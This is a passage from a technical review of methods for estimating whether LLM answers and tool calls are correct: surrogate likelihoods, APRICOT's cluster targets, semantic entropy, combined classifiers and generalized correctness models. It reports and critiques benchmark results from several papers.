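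Raw likelihood is biased towards generic values. Suppose a refund call contains the currency "USD" and a customer's order number. The surrogate might give "USD" a probability of 0.90 with the customer's request in the prompt and 0.85 without it. For the order number, the probabilities might be 0.60 and 0.0001. Zhao and colleagues subtract the two log-probabilities, which leaves 0.06 for the currency and 8.7 for the order number. The order number clearly came from the request, while "USD" would have been likely without it. On one set of tool calls, this difference had an AUROC between 0.72 and 0.79 for three agents, which was 0.07 to 0.28 higher than the AUROC of their stated confidence.

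The yes-or-no score had a smaller advantage, beating stated confidence by only 0.022 on average across five datasets, including that one. The largest gap was on 139 hard programming problems, where the surrogate reached 0.825 and the agent's stated confidence 0.598, but that test used a larger open model. Resampling, which had improved GPT-4's scores in 2023, did little for two commercial agents that repeated the same call 94–96% of the time. Resampling's AUROC was between 0.57 and 0.62, against 0.72 to 0.77 for the surrogate's likelihoods.

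The method needs no training, but it needs some graded examples so that the developer can tell when to reverse the score. In some settings, the surrogate gave a wrong call a higher probability than a right one because the right one contained an unusual value. Zhao and colleagues also limit their claims to actions that a reader could judge from the context alone.

Scoring a whole task is harder. King, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Reasoning Graphs*, included a surrogate among their baselines for agents running on GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and MiniMax-M3. The surrogate, Qwen-3.8 27B, scored each attempt by the average likelihood of the agent's final action:

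| Tasks | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Software repair | 0.10 | 0.47 |
| Business workflows | 0.22 | 0.61 |
| Varied long tasks | 0.16 | 0.46 |

On software repair, the surrogate had an ECE of 0.10, while asking the same Qwen model for a percentage gave 0.18. The surrogate's scores clustered around 0.69, close to the agents' success rate of 0.73, so they were nearly constant and ranked the attempts no better than chance. The percentages ranked them better, with an AUROC of 0.66. A mistake that ruins a long task can occur many steps before the final action, which may itself be ordinary.

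Surrogates of this kind also need the exact input that the agent had at each step. King and colleagues left their surrogate out of a second experiment, on agents running in Codex and Claude Code, because they would have had to reconstruct that input.

### Whether commercial models now expose probabilities

The original reason for using a surrogate still partly applies. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Using GPT-6*, developers must remove requests for log-probabilities unless they set the model's reasoning effort to "none". GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna offer that setting, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't. In the forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, developers reported that the earlier models GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4 returned log-probabilities with reasoning switched off, but that requesting several alternatives per token often caused a server error.

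A developer who wants probabilities from these models therefore has to give up their reasoning, which would probably lower accuracy on hard questions. The probabilities of generated tokens are enough for a yes-or-no score, but computing the likelihood of another model's answer requires probabilities for text in the scoring model's input. Open models provide both kinds of probabilities.

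## Training a small text model to score question and answer

A developer who can see only a model's text can still train an evaluator on that text. *Calibrating Large Language Models Using Their Generations Only* (Ulmer, Gubri and colleagues, 2024) describes one such method, APRICOT (auxiliary prediction of confidence targets). Its evaluator is DeBERTaV3, a text model far smaller than the models it scores, which reads the question and the finished answer and outputs a confidence. APRICOT needs no token probabilities, hidden states or extra samples from the target model, but it does need thousands of graded answers, from which it derives its training targets.

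### From graded answers to cluster accuracies

The target models were OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and Vicuna v1.5, an open model with 7 billion parameters built on Llama 2. Each answered about 12,000 training questions from TriviaQA and about 12,000 from CoQA, which asks conversational questions about a passage the model can read. Ulmer and colleagues set aside another 1,500 questions from each dataset for choosing settings and 1,500 for testing.

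An answer counted as right if it contained the reference answer word for word, or if its ROUGE-L score against the reference was above 0.3. ROUGE-L measures how many words two texts share in the same order. This threshold is low enough to accept some wrong answers. For example, "Thomas Edison" would count as right when the reference was "Thomas Jefferson", because the names share one word out of two and have a ROUGE-L score of 0.5.

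Next, a sentence-embedding model converts each question, without its answer, into a vector, placing questions with similar meanings close together. A clustering algorithm called HDBSCAN then groups densely packed vectors into clusters from the bottom up. The developer has to choose only the minimum cluster size, which was three questions, and not the number of clusters. HDBSCAN leaves isolated questions outside every cluster, and Ulmer and colleagues don't explain how they set targets for those questions.

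Some of the resulting clusters are very narrow. One contains three questions about the number of fluid ounces in an imperial pint, half a pint and a quarter of a pint. Others are looser, such as one that groups questions about the colours of the rainbow with questions about the light-sensitive cells of the eye. On CoQA, one cluster consists of "Who was murdered?" and several copies of "who was killed?". These questions probably refer to different passages, so their similar wording is weak evidence that they are equally hard.

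Each answer's target is the share of right answers in its question's cluster:

$$t_i = \frac{1}{|C(i)|}\sum_{j\in C(i)} z_j$$

Here C(i) is the cluster that contains question i, and z_j is the correctness label of the answer to question j. Training adjusts DeBERTaV3 to minimise the average of (s_i − t_i)², where s_i is its score. Only training uses the clusters. The evaluator scores a new question and answer directly from their text.

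If a cluster contains five questions and the target model answers three correctly, all five answers have a training target of 0.6, including the two wrong ones.

### An ideal evaluator that ignores the answer

These targets reward an evaluator for not distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. The table compares two ways of scoring the five answers:

| Scores | Training loss | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
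| 0.6 for all five | 0 | 0.24 |
| 1 for the three right answers, 0 for the two wrong ones | 0.24 | 0 |

The second evaluator is perfect by any ordinary standard, but its training loss is (3 × 0.16 + 2 × 0.36) / 5 = 0.24, so training would push it towards the first.

The same holds in general, because an evaluator trained with squared error learns to predict the average target of the examples it can't tell apart. Once the clusters are fixed, the question alone determines the target, so the average is the same whatever the answer. If an evaluator learned the targets perfectly, its score would depend only on the question's cluster and not on the answer.

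Such an evaluator could still get a low ECE and a fair AUROC, like the imagined probe that detected only whether a question was about tax law or history. Ulmer and colleagues cite a proof that the calibration error of a predictor based on nearest-neighbour clusters approaches zero as the amount of data grows without limit. But a predictor can be calibrated without being able to tell right answers from wrong ones within a cluster.

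Like APRICOT, P(IK) has a question-level target, so all answers to a question share the same target. P(IK) averages over repeated answers to one question, while APRICOT averages over single answers to similar questions. ActCab also averages its targets, but avoids this problem by grouping examples by their answers as well as their questions, so two answers to the same question can have different targets.

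### Why adding the answer still helped

Ulmer and colleagues tested how much each part of the input contributed by training separate evaluators with more or less of it. The table gives AUROC:

| Evaluator's input | Vicuna, TriviaQA | Vicuna, CoQA | GPT-3.5, TriviaQA | GPT-3.5, CoQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Question and answer | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.82 |
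| Question, answer and the model's stated percentage | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| Question and answer with step-by-step reasoning | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.72 |

The question alone accounts for much of the performance, as expected from the targets. It also gave a slightly lower ECE than question and answer together in all four cases, by 0.01 to 0.02. But adding the answer raised AUROC by about 0.10 in three of the four cases, so the evaluator must be using the answer in those cases.

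Part of the explanation may be that each target includes the answer's own grade. Suppose a cluster has n questions, r is the probability that this answer is right given what the evaluator can see, and m is the expected accuracy on the other questions in the cluster. The expected target is

$$E[t] = \frac{r}{n} + \frac{n-1}{n}\,m$$

With n = 3 and m = 0.6, an answer that looks 90% likely to be right has an expected target of 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7, and one that looks 30% likely has 0.1 + 0.4 = 0.5. A real evaluator can't recover a cluster's exact accuracy from the question, so it gains from using an estimate of r. The scores are closer together than the probabilities, but AUROC depends only on their order. In a cluster of 30 questions, the same two answers would have expected targets of 0.61 and 0.59.

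Most of APRICOT's clusters contain only three questions, so this effect could be substantial. Small clusters make the targets noisy, since the accuracy of three answers typically differs from a true rate of 0.6 by about 0.28. But they also make each target depend more on whether its own answer is correct. If a cluster had only one question, the target would be that answer's correctness label.

The answer can also help the evaluator predict m. A model that confuses imperial pints with American ones will give 16 fluid ounces for a pint instead of 20, and will probably get half and quarter pints wrong as well. From the answer "16", the evaluator can predict low accuracy across the cluster. Retraining the evaluator with each answer's own grade left out of its target could separate this effect from the first, but Ulmer and colleagues don't report such a test.

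Both explanations require DeBERTaV3 to detect something in the answer related to its correctness. This may be why including the answer added only 0.01 for GPT-3.5 on TriviaQA, a difference well within the margin of error. GPT-3.5 got 85% of those questions right, and a much smaller model may not have learned enough trivia to detect the errors.

Ulmer and colleagues write that step-by-step reasoning improved results further, but in their results it lowered AUROC or left it unchanged. Vicuna could generate at most 50 tokens, which leaves little room for reasoning. The stated percentage was more useful for calibration. For GPT-3.5 on TriviaQA, it lowered ECE from 0.06 to 0.03 without changing AUROC.

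### Results with cluster and binary targets

Ulmer and colleagues also trained a version of APRICOT on ordinary correctness labels. The last column of the table shows what a constant score equal to the model's accuracy would achieve:

| Answers | AUROC, cluster | AUROC, binary | ECE, cluster | ECE, binary | Brier, cluster | Brier, binary | Brier, constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, TriviaQA (58% right) | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.24 |
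| Vicuna, CoQA (44% right) | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| GPT-3.5, TriviaQA (85% right) | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| GPT-3.5, CoQA (55% right) | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.02 | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.25 |

APRICOT with cluster targets ranked answers better than the average likelihood of the answer's tokens did. The likelihood's AUROC was 0.79 for Vicuna on TriviaQA and 0.69 or 0.70 in the other three cases. APRICOT's weakest result was for GPT-3.5 on TriviaQA, where its Brier score was barely better than the constant's.

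The cluster targets improved on binary ones mainly in calibration. On CoQA, the two versions ranked answers equally well. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the targets, because the binary version also used a different loss. It minimised log loss with weights that made right and wrong answers count equally overall, which distorts probabilities. For example, if 85% of a group of GPT-3.5's trivia answers are right and the evaluator can't tell them apart, weighted log loss is smallest when each answer scores 0.5 rather than 0.85.

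The weights can't be the whole explanation, because scores clustered around 0.5 would have given a Brier score of about 0.25, not 0.14. Testing whether averaging itself helps would require training on both kinds of target with the same unweighted squared error. Evidence from probes is mixed. Averaged targets improved ActCab's calibration, but CoCal did slightly better with binary labels. *Influences on LLM Calibration* (2025) also found that the choice of loss matters and recommends focal loss, a variant of log loss that puts less weight on examples the evaluator already predicts well.

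### An inconsistency in the verbalised baselines

Ulmer and colleagues also asked the target models to state their own confidence, and reported that these statements often had a lower ECE than APRICOT. Some of the figures behind this comparison can't be right. For example, when Vicuna described its confidence on CoQA with phrases from "very low" to "very high", the reported ECE was 0.00 and the Brier score was 0.45.

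To see the conflict, take a bin in which every answer has the score s and a share a of the answers is right. The bin's Brier score is (s − a)² + a(1 − a). The first term is at most |s − a|, because the gap can't exceed 1, and the second is at most 0.25. Averaging over the bins gives

$$\text{Brier} \le \text{ECE} + 0.25$$

A Brier score of 0.45 requires an ECE of at least about 0.2. This minimum is slightly lower when scores within a bin differ.

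Vicuna's phrases on TriviaQA have the same problem, with an ECE of 0.02 and a Brier score of 0.38. Vicuna produced a usable phrase for only 19% of its answers on TriviaQA and 66% on CoQA, so the two measures may cover different answers. Ulmer and colleagues don't mention the discrepancy. Ulmer's doctoral thesis, *On Uncertainty In Natural Language Processing* (2024), repeats the figures.

The Platt scaling baseline also looks odd. It had a Brier score of 0.30 on CoQA when applied to Vicuna's answer likelihoods, even though Platt scaling can produce a constant score of 0.5, which would get 0.25.

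These conflicts don't affect APRICOT's own results, which satisfy the bound, and some verbalised baselines may still be well calibrated. On TriviaQA, GPT-3.5's stated percentages had an ECE of 0.01 and a Brier score of 0.13, as one would expect from a model that is right 85% of the time and nearly always reports a confidence close to that. Their AUROC was 0.63, compared with 0.72 for APRICOT. The near-zero ECEs for Vicuna's phrases, however, are not evidence that a model's own statements are better calibrated than a trained evaluator.

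### Moving to a different set of questions

Zhang and colleagues retested APRICOT on three open models as a competitor to GrACE, their one-pass method. They used TriviaQA and a free-text version of SciQ, and first trained and tested on the same set:

| Target model | TriviaQA: AUROC | TriviaQA: ECE | SciQ: AUROC | SciQ: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 3.8B | 0.784 | 0.097 | 0.765 | 0.071 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.816 | 0.119 | 0.820 | 0.084 |
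| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.744 | 0.098 | 0.699 | 0.171 |

Another team reproduced APRICOT's ranking ability, with Llama 2 results close to the original ones for Vicuna, a fine-tuned Llama 2. Llama 3.1's answers were harder to score. On SciQ, APRICOT's Brier score for them was 0.242, slightly worse than the 0.234 from giving every answer the same confidence.

Zhang and colleagues then trained on one set and tested on the other. APRICOT's AUROC fell by 16.0% on average. This probably means a drop of 0.16, since they use "%" for percentage-point differences elsewhere, but on either reading AUROC fell from between 0.7 and 0.8 to around 0.6. The AUROC of GrACE, which uses the target model's own hidden states, fell by only 3.9% in the same test.

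They attribute APRICOT's drop to its reliance on the meaning of the question, a shortcut that works within one dataset. This fits the way the targets are built. An evaluator trained on trivia learns which kinds of trivia the target model tends to get wrong, which is little help in predicting its errors on science questions. The test doesn't prove that the targets caused the drop, because GrACE also uses a much larger model than APRICOT and has white-box access. Retraining APRICOT with binary labels and repeating the transfer test would be more informative.

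### The 2026 test on GPT-4.1

APRICOT did far worse in a test from August 2026. Mbacke, Belbahri and Loaiza-Ganem (2026), in *Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models*, ran it on three models from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family, using the default settings in Ulmer and colleagues' code. The questions came from CommonsenseQA and SciQ, both multiple choice here, from Natural Questions, which consists of real Google searches, and from SimpleQA. The figures are averages over five runs:

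| Questions | GPT-4.1: AUROC | GPT-4.1: ECE | Mini: AUROC | Mini: ECE | Nano: AUROC | Nano: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 0.494 | 0.660 | 0.498 | 0.584 | 0.508 | 0.462 |
| Natural Questions | 0.457 | 0.148 | 0.504 | 0.011 | 0.496 | 0.221 |
| SciQ | 0.452 | 0.966 | 0.456 | 0.959 | 0.543 | 0.915 |
| SimpleQA | 0.489 | 0.312 | 0.412 | 0.766 | 0.490 | 0.943 |

APRICOT's AUROC ranged from 0.412 to 0.543, about chance. Mbacke and colleagues acknowledge that tuning APRICOT for each task would probably have improved it. They consider the comparison fair because their own method, a small classifier that combines several signals, needs no tuning, although they chose that classifier's settings by cross-validation. Tuning may matter a great deal for APRICOT. Ulmer and colleagues ran 50 tuning trials for each combination of target model, question set and type of target, and selected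 learning rates that differed almost sevenfold, so a single default is unlikely to suit every task.

Poor tuning doesn't easily explain the ECE values, though. An evaluator that learned only the average accuracy, and gave it as the score for every answer, would have an ECE near zero. An ECE of 0.966 requires accuracy near 0 or 1 and almost all scores near the opposite extreme. GPT-4.1 surely gets most of SciQ's multiple-choice science questions right, so its answers must have scored near 0. On SimpleQA, which is very hard for a small model, the nano model's ECE of 0.943 implies scores near 1 for answers that were nearly all wrong.

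Swapping the labels for right and wrong somewhere between training and testing could have produced both patterns. An evaluator trained to predict the error rate would give 0.02 to answers that are right 98% of the time, for an ECE of 0.96. The one very low value in the table, 0.011, is also compatible with a swap if the mini model got about half of the Natural Questions right, because its accuracy and error rate would then be about equal. This is only an inference from the published numbers, and Mbacke and colleagues don't discuss it.

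Swapped labels wouldn't explain the evaluator's failure to rank answers. Reversing every score would turn an AUROC of 0.412 into 0.588, but it would raise the average AUROC over the twelve cases only from 0.48 to 0.52. The evaluator had apparently learned little more than an average.

High accuracy may have contributed to the result on SciQ. If a model answers 97% of questions correctly and its errors are scattered at random, 91% of three-question clusters have a target of exactly 1, which leaves the evaluator very few examples of failure. DeBERTaV3 may also lack the knowledge needed to detect GPT-4.1's mistakes, as seemed to be the case with GPT-3.5's trivia answers.

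The answers could be ranked by correctness better than chance. When Mbacke and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 for the probability that its own answer was correct, AUROC was 0.895 on SciQ and between 0.632 and 0.743 on the other three datasets.

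## Combining several signals in a small classifier

For GPT-4, a weighted average of two confidence scores worked better than either score alone. A trained classifier can combine many more signals. Mbacke and colleagues built one from data that most developers already have from testing a model on graded questions before deployment. Their classifier takes existing confidence scores for an answer and the target model's record on similar past questions, and it is trained to predict whether that answer is correct. APRICOT instead uses the record on similar questions as the training target, so training favors an evaluator that doesn't use the answer.

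### Semantic entropy

Several of the input scores measure how much a model's answers differ when it answers the same question repeatedly. The best known is semantic entropy, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, introduced. The developer samples several answers and groups those that mean the same thing. Two answers belong together if each implies the other in the context of the question, as judged by a small language model trained to detect implication. If group g has probability p_g, then

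$$\text{SE} = -\sum_g p_g \ln p_g$$

In Kuhn and colleagues' example, a model asked for the capital of France outputs "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with probability 0.4 and "London" with probability 0.1. The entropy is 0.94 if these are treated as three different answers and 0.33 if the first two are grouped. The lower value better reflects how little the answers differ in meaning.

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, also tested a version that needs only text, in which p_g is the share of sampled answers in group g. Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, standard semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy without grouping and 0.698 for P(True). Like any measure of spread, it misses errors that the model repeats every time. (*Embedding Semantic Entropy*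 (2026) groups answers by the distance between their embeddings instead, which avoids the implication model.)

### The feature vector and the classifier

Mbacke and colleagues divide the graded questions into a training set and a reference set. For each question they want to score, they find the 20 reference questions with the most similar embeddings. These provide 44 features: the 20 correctness labels, the 20 similarities, and the mean and standard deviation of each group. With c existing scores S₁ to S_c, the full vector is

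$$x = (S_1,\dots,S_c,\; y_1,\dots,y_{20},\,\bar y,\,\sigma_y,\; r_1,\dots,r_{20},\,\bar r,\,\sigma_r)$$

where y is a past correctness label and r is a similarity. The existing scores are the target model's stated confidence in its answer, semantic entropy and three other measures of disagreement, so c = 5 and the vector has 49 entries. The paper calls the stated confidence P(True), although it is a number the model writes and not a token probability.

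The classifier is either a logistic regression or a random forest. The logistic regression penalizes large weights, which sets many of them to exactly zero. The random forest can also learn combinations of signals, such as using the past record only when the past questions are very similar. Temperature scaling, fitted on held-out answers, then adjusts the scores.

Suppose a user asks when a certain bridge opened, and the model answers "1931" with a stated confidence of 0.90. Of 20 extra answers, 11 say 1931, six say 1932 and three say 1929, which gives a semantic entropy of 0.97. The model got seven of the 20 most similar past questions right, so its record is 0.35. Suppose also that the logistic regression gives weight to only these three features:

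$$h = -2.0 + 1.5(0.90) - 1.2(0.97) + 2.0(0.35) \approx -1.11$$

This gives a score of σ(−1.11) ≈ 0.25. With a temperature of 1.4, the final score is σ(−1.11/1.4) ≈ 0.31, far below the stated 0.90. The final score would have been 0.51 if all 20 extra answers had agreed, and 0.69 if the model had also got 18 of the 20 similar questions right.

Of the classifier's inputs, only the stated confidence depends on the answer being scored. The past record comes from the question, and Mbacke and colleagues compute the disagreement scores from the 20 extra answers alone. If the model had answered "1929" with the same stated confidence, the score would still be 0.31, even though 17 of the 20 extra answers contradict it. Their classifier doesn't include a feature for the share of extra answers that agree with the scored one, which would fix this with almost no extra computation.

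### Results on the GPT-4.1 models

The tests used the same three GPT-4.1 models and four question sets on which APRICOT performed at chance. The table gives AUROC for the largest model. "Best sampling score" is the best of the four disagreement measures, and the last column shows the classifier's result without those measures.

| Questions | Stated confidence | Best sampling score | Full classifier | Classifier without sampling |
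|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 0.743 | 0.645 | 0.770 | 0.747 |
| Natural Questions | 0.715 | 0.709 | 0.774 | 0.735 |
| SciQ | 0.895 | 0.653 | 0.911 | 0.894 |
| SimpleQA | 0.632 | 0.769 | 0.782 | 0.667 |

The full classifier had the highest AUROC in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and question set. It averaged 0.792, compared with 0.720 for stated confidence and 0.711 for the best sampling score. The combination helps partly because the two kinds of score fail on different questions. Stated confidence was much better than sampling on SciQ's multiple-choice questions but much worse on SimpleQA's questions about obscure facts. On SimpleQA, though, the classifier's lead over the best sampling score was only 0.013, less than the typical variation between runs.

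Most of the improvement depends on the sampling scores, which require 20 extra answers per question. Without them, the classifier's average AUROC was 0.734, so adding the past record to stated confidence gained only about 0.015. The paper doesn't test the full classifier without the past record, so it is unclear how much the record adds when the sampling scores are included.

The reported results may also be slightly too high. Mbacke and colleagues report the better of the logistic regression and the random forest, and in every test the reported figure is at least as high as either classifier's average. This would be expected if they used the test questions to pick the better classifier in each run. The choice matters most for Llama 4 Maverick, an open model, on SciQ, where the reported figure is 0.857. The logistic regression averaged 0.817 and the random forest 0.842, both below the 0.853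 for stated confidence.

Temperature scaling of the stated confidence, a much simpler method that needs neither extra answers nor a past record, was often as well calibrated as the full classifier. It had a lower ECE in five of the 12 cases and tied in one. On Natural Questions with GPT-4.1, for instance, its ECE was 0.016 and the classifier's was 0.029. But it did badly on SimpleQA, where its ECE was 0.183 and the classifier's was 0.040. Platt scaling would have been a stronger baseline there because, unlike temperature scaling, it can move scores from above 0.5 to below it.

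### Can more features make calibration worse?

An ideal predictor outputs the exact probability that an answer is correct given its features, so it is perfectly calibrated whatever those features are. With no features, it gives every answer a probability equal to the overall accuracy, and its ECE is still zero. Mbacke and colleagues argue that, under mild conditions, adding informative features cannot worsen calibration and can improve it. For an ideal predictor, the first claim is true but the second is false, because there is no calibration error to remove.

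Combining several signals can improve discrimination, the ability to separate right answers from wrong ones. *Calibeating* (2022) illustrates the difference between calibration and discrimination with two weather forecasters in a place where it rains every other day. One forecasts 100% on rainy days and 0% on dry days, and the other always forecasts 50%. Both are calibrated, but the first has a Brier score of 0 and the second has a score of 0.25.

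*The role of the information set for forecasting* (Holzmann and Eulert, 2014) proves that, for ideal forecasts, more information never worsens the expected value of a proper score, such as the Brier score or log loss, and improves it whenever the forecast changes. The proof assumes that the forecaster has the right model and makes no estimation errors.

A fitted classifier makes estimation errors, and extra features can add to them. In *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence*, Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) studied logistic regression without a penalty on its weights. The fitted model was overconfident even though a logistic model had generated the data. With d features and n training examples, its calibration error grew roughly in proportion to d/n when n was much larger than d. Going from five features to 49 with the same number of examples would make this error about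 ten times as large. A penalty on the weights usually reduces the error, and temperature scaling can correct some of what remains. Mbacke and colleagues use both with their logistic regression, so their classifier should have a smaller calibration error than this theory suggests.

Their own results still include cases in which calibration got worse. Adding the past record to stated confidence gave a higher ECE than temperature scaling alone in seven of the 12 cases. The largest increase was from 0.015 to 0.062, for GPT-4.1 mini on Natural Questions. Adding the sampling scores as well lowered ECE in ten cases and raised it in two, by at most 0.004. The first comparison also changes the type of classifier, so the features may not be the only cause. Adding features therefore often improves calibration, but is not guaranteed to.

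### Scoring tool calls from a model's layers

The same approach works when the output is an action. *MICE for CATs* (Subramani, Eisner and colleagues, 2025) describes a classifier that predicts whether a model's proposed call to a software tool is correct. The method, MICE (model-internal confidence estimators), converts the hidden states of each intermediate layer into text, as if that layer were the last, and measures how similar that text is to the final call. The idea is that a call that takes shape gradually over many layers may be more reliable than one that appears only at the end. For Llama 3 8B, which has 32 layers, the classifier's inputs are the 31 similarity scores and the probability of the call itself.

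Subramani and colleagues trained logistic regressions and random forests on 1,500 graded calls to 50 tools and tested them on another 750. In the table, a correct call gains 1 point, making no call gains 0, and an incorrect call loses either 1 or 9 points. The system makes a call only when its score is above the best threshold for the penalty, which is 0.5 for a 1-point loss and 0.9 for a 9-point loss. The ECE values are for a smoothed version of the metric.

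| Score for Llama 3 8B's calls | ECE | Average points, penalty of 1 | Average points, penalty of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the call | 0.184 | 0.015 | −0.323 |
| Probability, rescaled by histogram binning | 0.041 | 0.033 | 0.000 |
| MICE, random forest | 0.040 | 0.100 | 0.024 |
| MICE, random forest, unseen tools | 0.065 | 0.011 | −0.016 |

Rescaling the probability gave almost the same ECE as MICE but was less useful for deciding which calls to make. With the larger penalty, rescaling gained nothing, while MICE could still identify some calls that were safe enough to make. MICE's extra features improved discrimination and left calibration about the same, as the theory for ideal predictors would suggest.

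That advantage disappeared on tools missing from the training data, where MICE did no better than rescaling. MICE also needs white-box access and a separate language model to compare the texts. *Harnessing the Latent Space* (Subramani, 2026) describes a successor, ACUTE, that avoids the separate model by using the hidden states directly. Averaged over six models, one version of ACUTE raised a measure of decision quality for tool calls from 0.78 to 0.88, where 1 means always making the right choice. Its calibration was slightly worse than that of histogram binning, with a smoothed ECE of 0.06 compared with 0.02. On summaries of scientific papers, ACUTE barely improved decisions.

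### The 2024 version and its transfer between models

The earlier paper *Large Language Model Confidence Estimation via Black-Box Access* (Pedapati, Dhurandhar and colleagues, 2024) used logistic regression on 11 features computed from text alone. The researchers sampled several answers to the original prompt, then changed the prompt in four ways: paraphrasing it, reordering its sentences, repeating a sentence and removing common words such as "the". For each of the five resulting sets of answers, they counted the different meanings and measured how many words the answers shared. The eleventh feature was whether parts of a longer answer contradicted each other.

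Trained on 1,000 graded answers, the classifier had a higher AUROC than every other method on all 16 combinations of four models and four question sets. For Mistral 7B on SQuAD, which asks questions about a supplied passage, it reached 0.84, compared with 0.70 for the best alternative. The alternatives were mostly single scores not trained on graded answers, so part of the lead comes from the training data.

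Pedapati and colleagues found that a classifier trained on one model's answers also worked on another's. The one trained on Llama 2 13B's answers had an AUROC between 0.90 and 0.94 on GPT-4's answers, compared with 0.91 to 0.96 for classifiers trained on GPT-4's own answers. The largest drop for any pair of models on the question sets was 0.08. They measured only how well the scores ranked answers, so the transferred scores may need rescaling when one model is more accurate than the other. They expected transfer between question sets to be harder but didn't test it.

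### How much data it needs, and questions with no close match

The 2024 classifier needs relatively little data. With 250 graded answers instead of 1,000, its AUROC on question answering fell by at most 0.07. MICE needed about 300 graded calls to beat a rescaled probability. With 150 or fewer, rescaling the probability alone worked better.

Mbacke and colleagues used between 4,326 and 10,000 graded questions per question set and trained a separate classifier for each set. Their method needs more graded questions because it uses some for training, temperature scaling and testing, and also needs a reference set that contains close matches for new questions. Choosing the reference questions to be as varied as possible improved the results only slightly over choosing them at random.

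When no similar past question exists, the search still returns the 20 nearest ones. Suppose a company launches a new product, and the nearest past questions are about an older one, on which the model was right 90% of the time. A logistic regression adds up its features separately, so the 90% raises the score by the same amount however similar the past questions are. Low similarity can lower the score, but it can't reduce the weight given to past accuracy. A random forest can learn to ignore past accuracy when similarity is low, if its training data included such cases. A safer option is to use a second classifier, trained without past accuracy, when the nearest matches fall below a chosen similarity. Mbacke and colleagues note that the method depends on finding good matches, but they don't test what happens without them.

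## One evaluator for many models, and whether self-knowledge helps

Most of the trained evaluators described so far learned from the graded answers of a single model, so a developer who switches models may have to collect new answers and retrain the evaluator. Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, trained one evaluator on the answers of eight models and found that it ranked answers better than evaluators trained separately for each model. They also found no consistent sign that models have private information about their own correctness, which would have been a reason to let each model judge itself.

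### Training on eight models' answers

The target models were Qwen2.5 in four sizes (3, 7, 32 and 72 billion parameters), Qwen3-8B, Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3 70B and Gemma 3 27B. Each answered the same MMLU questions in free text, and a judge model with access to the reference answers marked every response right or wrong. The responses averaged 198 tokens, and some mathematical ones exceeded 1,000.

The evaluator is Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned with LoRA much as in Kapoor and colleagues' method. Each training example contains the target model's name, the question, the response, a query about whether the response is correct, and the answer "yes" or "no". The log loss covers only that final word, and the score is the probability of "yes". Xiao and colleagues combined all eight models' answers, roughly 10,000 from each, into one training set and trained on it for a single pass. They call the result a generalized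 correctness model (GCM). For comparison, they also fine-tuned Qwen3-8B into single-model evaluators, each trained on one target model's answers. The test set had about 3,500 other questions.

The evaluators were well calibrated without any rescaling, but only at some batch sizes (the number of examples per training update). For a single-model evaluator, ECE was 0.146 with batches of one, 0.025 with batches of 16 and 0.102 with batches of 128. One pass over 10,000 answers gives about 10,000, 600 and 80 updates at these sizes, so the smallest batches may have trained the evaluator too much and the largest too little.

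### Results on familiar and unfamiliar models

The last two target models in the table were not among the eight used to train the GCM. Every target, including those two, had a single-model evaluator trained on its own answers.

| Target model | AUROC, single-model | AUROC, GCM | ECE, single-model | ECE, GCM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.857 | 0.890 | 0.017 | 0.023 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.811 | 0.865 | 0.037 | 0.029 |
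| Average of all eight | 0.825 | 0.866 | 0.026 | 0.024 |
| Phi-3-mini (new to the GCM) | 0.853 | 0.876 | 0.026 | 0.017 |
| Qwen3-32B (new to the GCM) | 0.876 | 0.877 | 0.022 | 0.029 |

The GCM ranked answers better for all eight familiar models, while calibration was about the same. Of the two results on new models, the Phi-3-mini result is more convincing, because five of the eight training models came from the Qwen family and none from the Phi family. A developer could apparently score a new model's answers to familiar kinds of questions without grading any of them first.

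Part of the GCM's lead comes from longer training, since it had eight times as many examples and updates as each single-model evaluator. When Xiao and colleagues trained both kinds until they stopped improving on held-out data, the single-model evaluator for Llama 3.1 8B reached an AUROC of 0.894, slightly above the GCM's original score, and the GCM reached 0.912. The gap shrank from 0.033 to 0.018, and the smaller gap is a better estimate of what other models' answers contribute.

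The pattern also held when models translated questions into database queries. On Spider, a GCM trained on six models' queries had an AUROC of 0.891 for Qwen2.5 7B and 0.929 for Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 0.838 and 0.901 for single-model evaluators.

In a selective prediction test that capped errors at 5% of released answers, the GCM allowed 30.0% more coverage than Llama 3 70B's own P(True) scores and 10.8% more than a single-model evaluator. Those P(True) scores were a weak baseline, with an AUROC of 0.584. Scoring takes 0.125 seconds per answer because the GCM only reads the text and outputs one word.

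For developers who can't train a model, Xiao and colleagues put five similar questions and the target model's graded answers to them in the evaluator's prompt. This raised Qwen3-32B's AUROC on Llama 3.1 8B's answers from 0.833 to 0.862, but ECE was still 0.103 and each score took 2.6 seconds. The same examples didn't help the smaller Qwen3-8B.

### From exam questions to trivia

Xiao and colleagues conclude that the GCM transfers better between models than between datasets. On TriviaQA, the GCM trained on MMLU had an ECE of 0.105, compared with 0.023 for a single-model evaluator trained on TriviaQA. Their AUROCs were nearly identical, at 0.896 and 0.895. The GCM therefore ranked answers by how likely they were to be right about as well as the other evaluator did, but its scores were less well calibrated.

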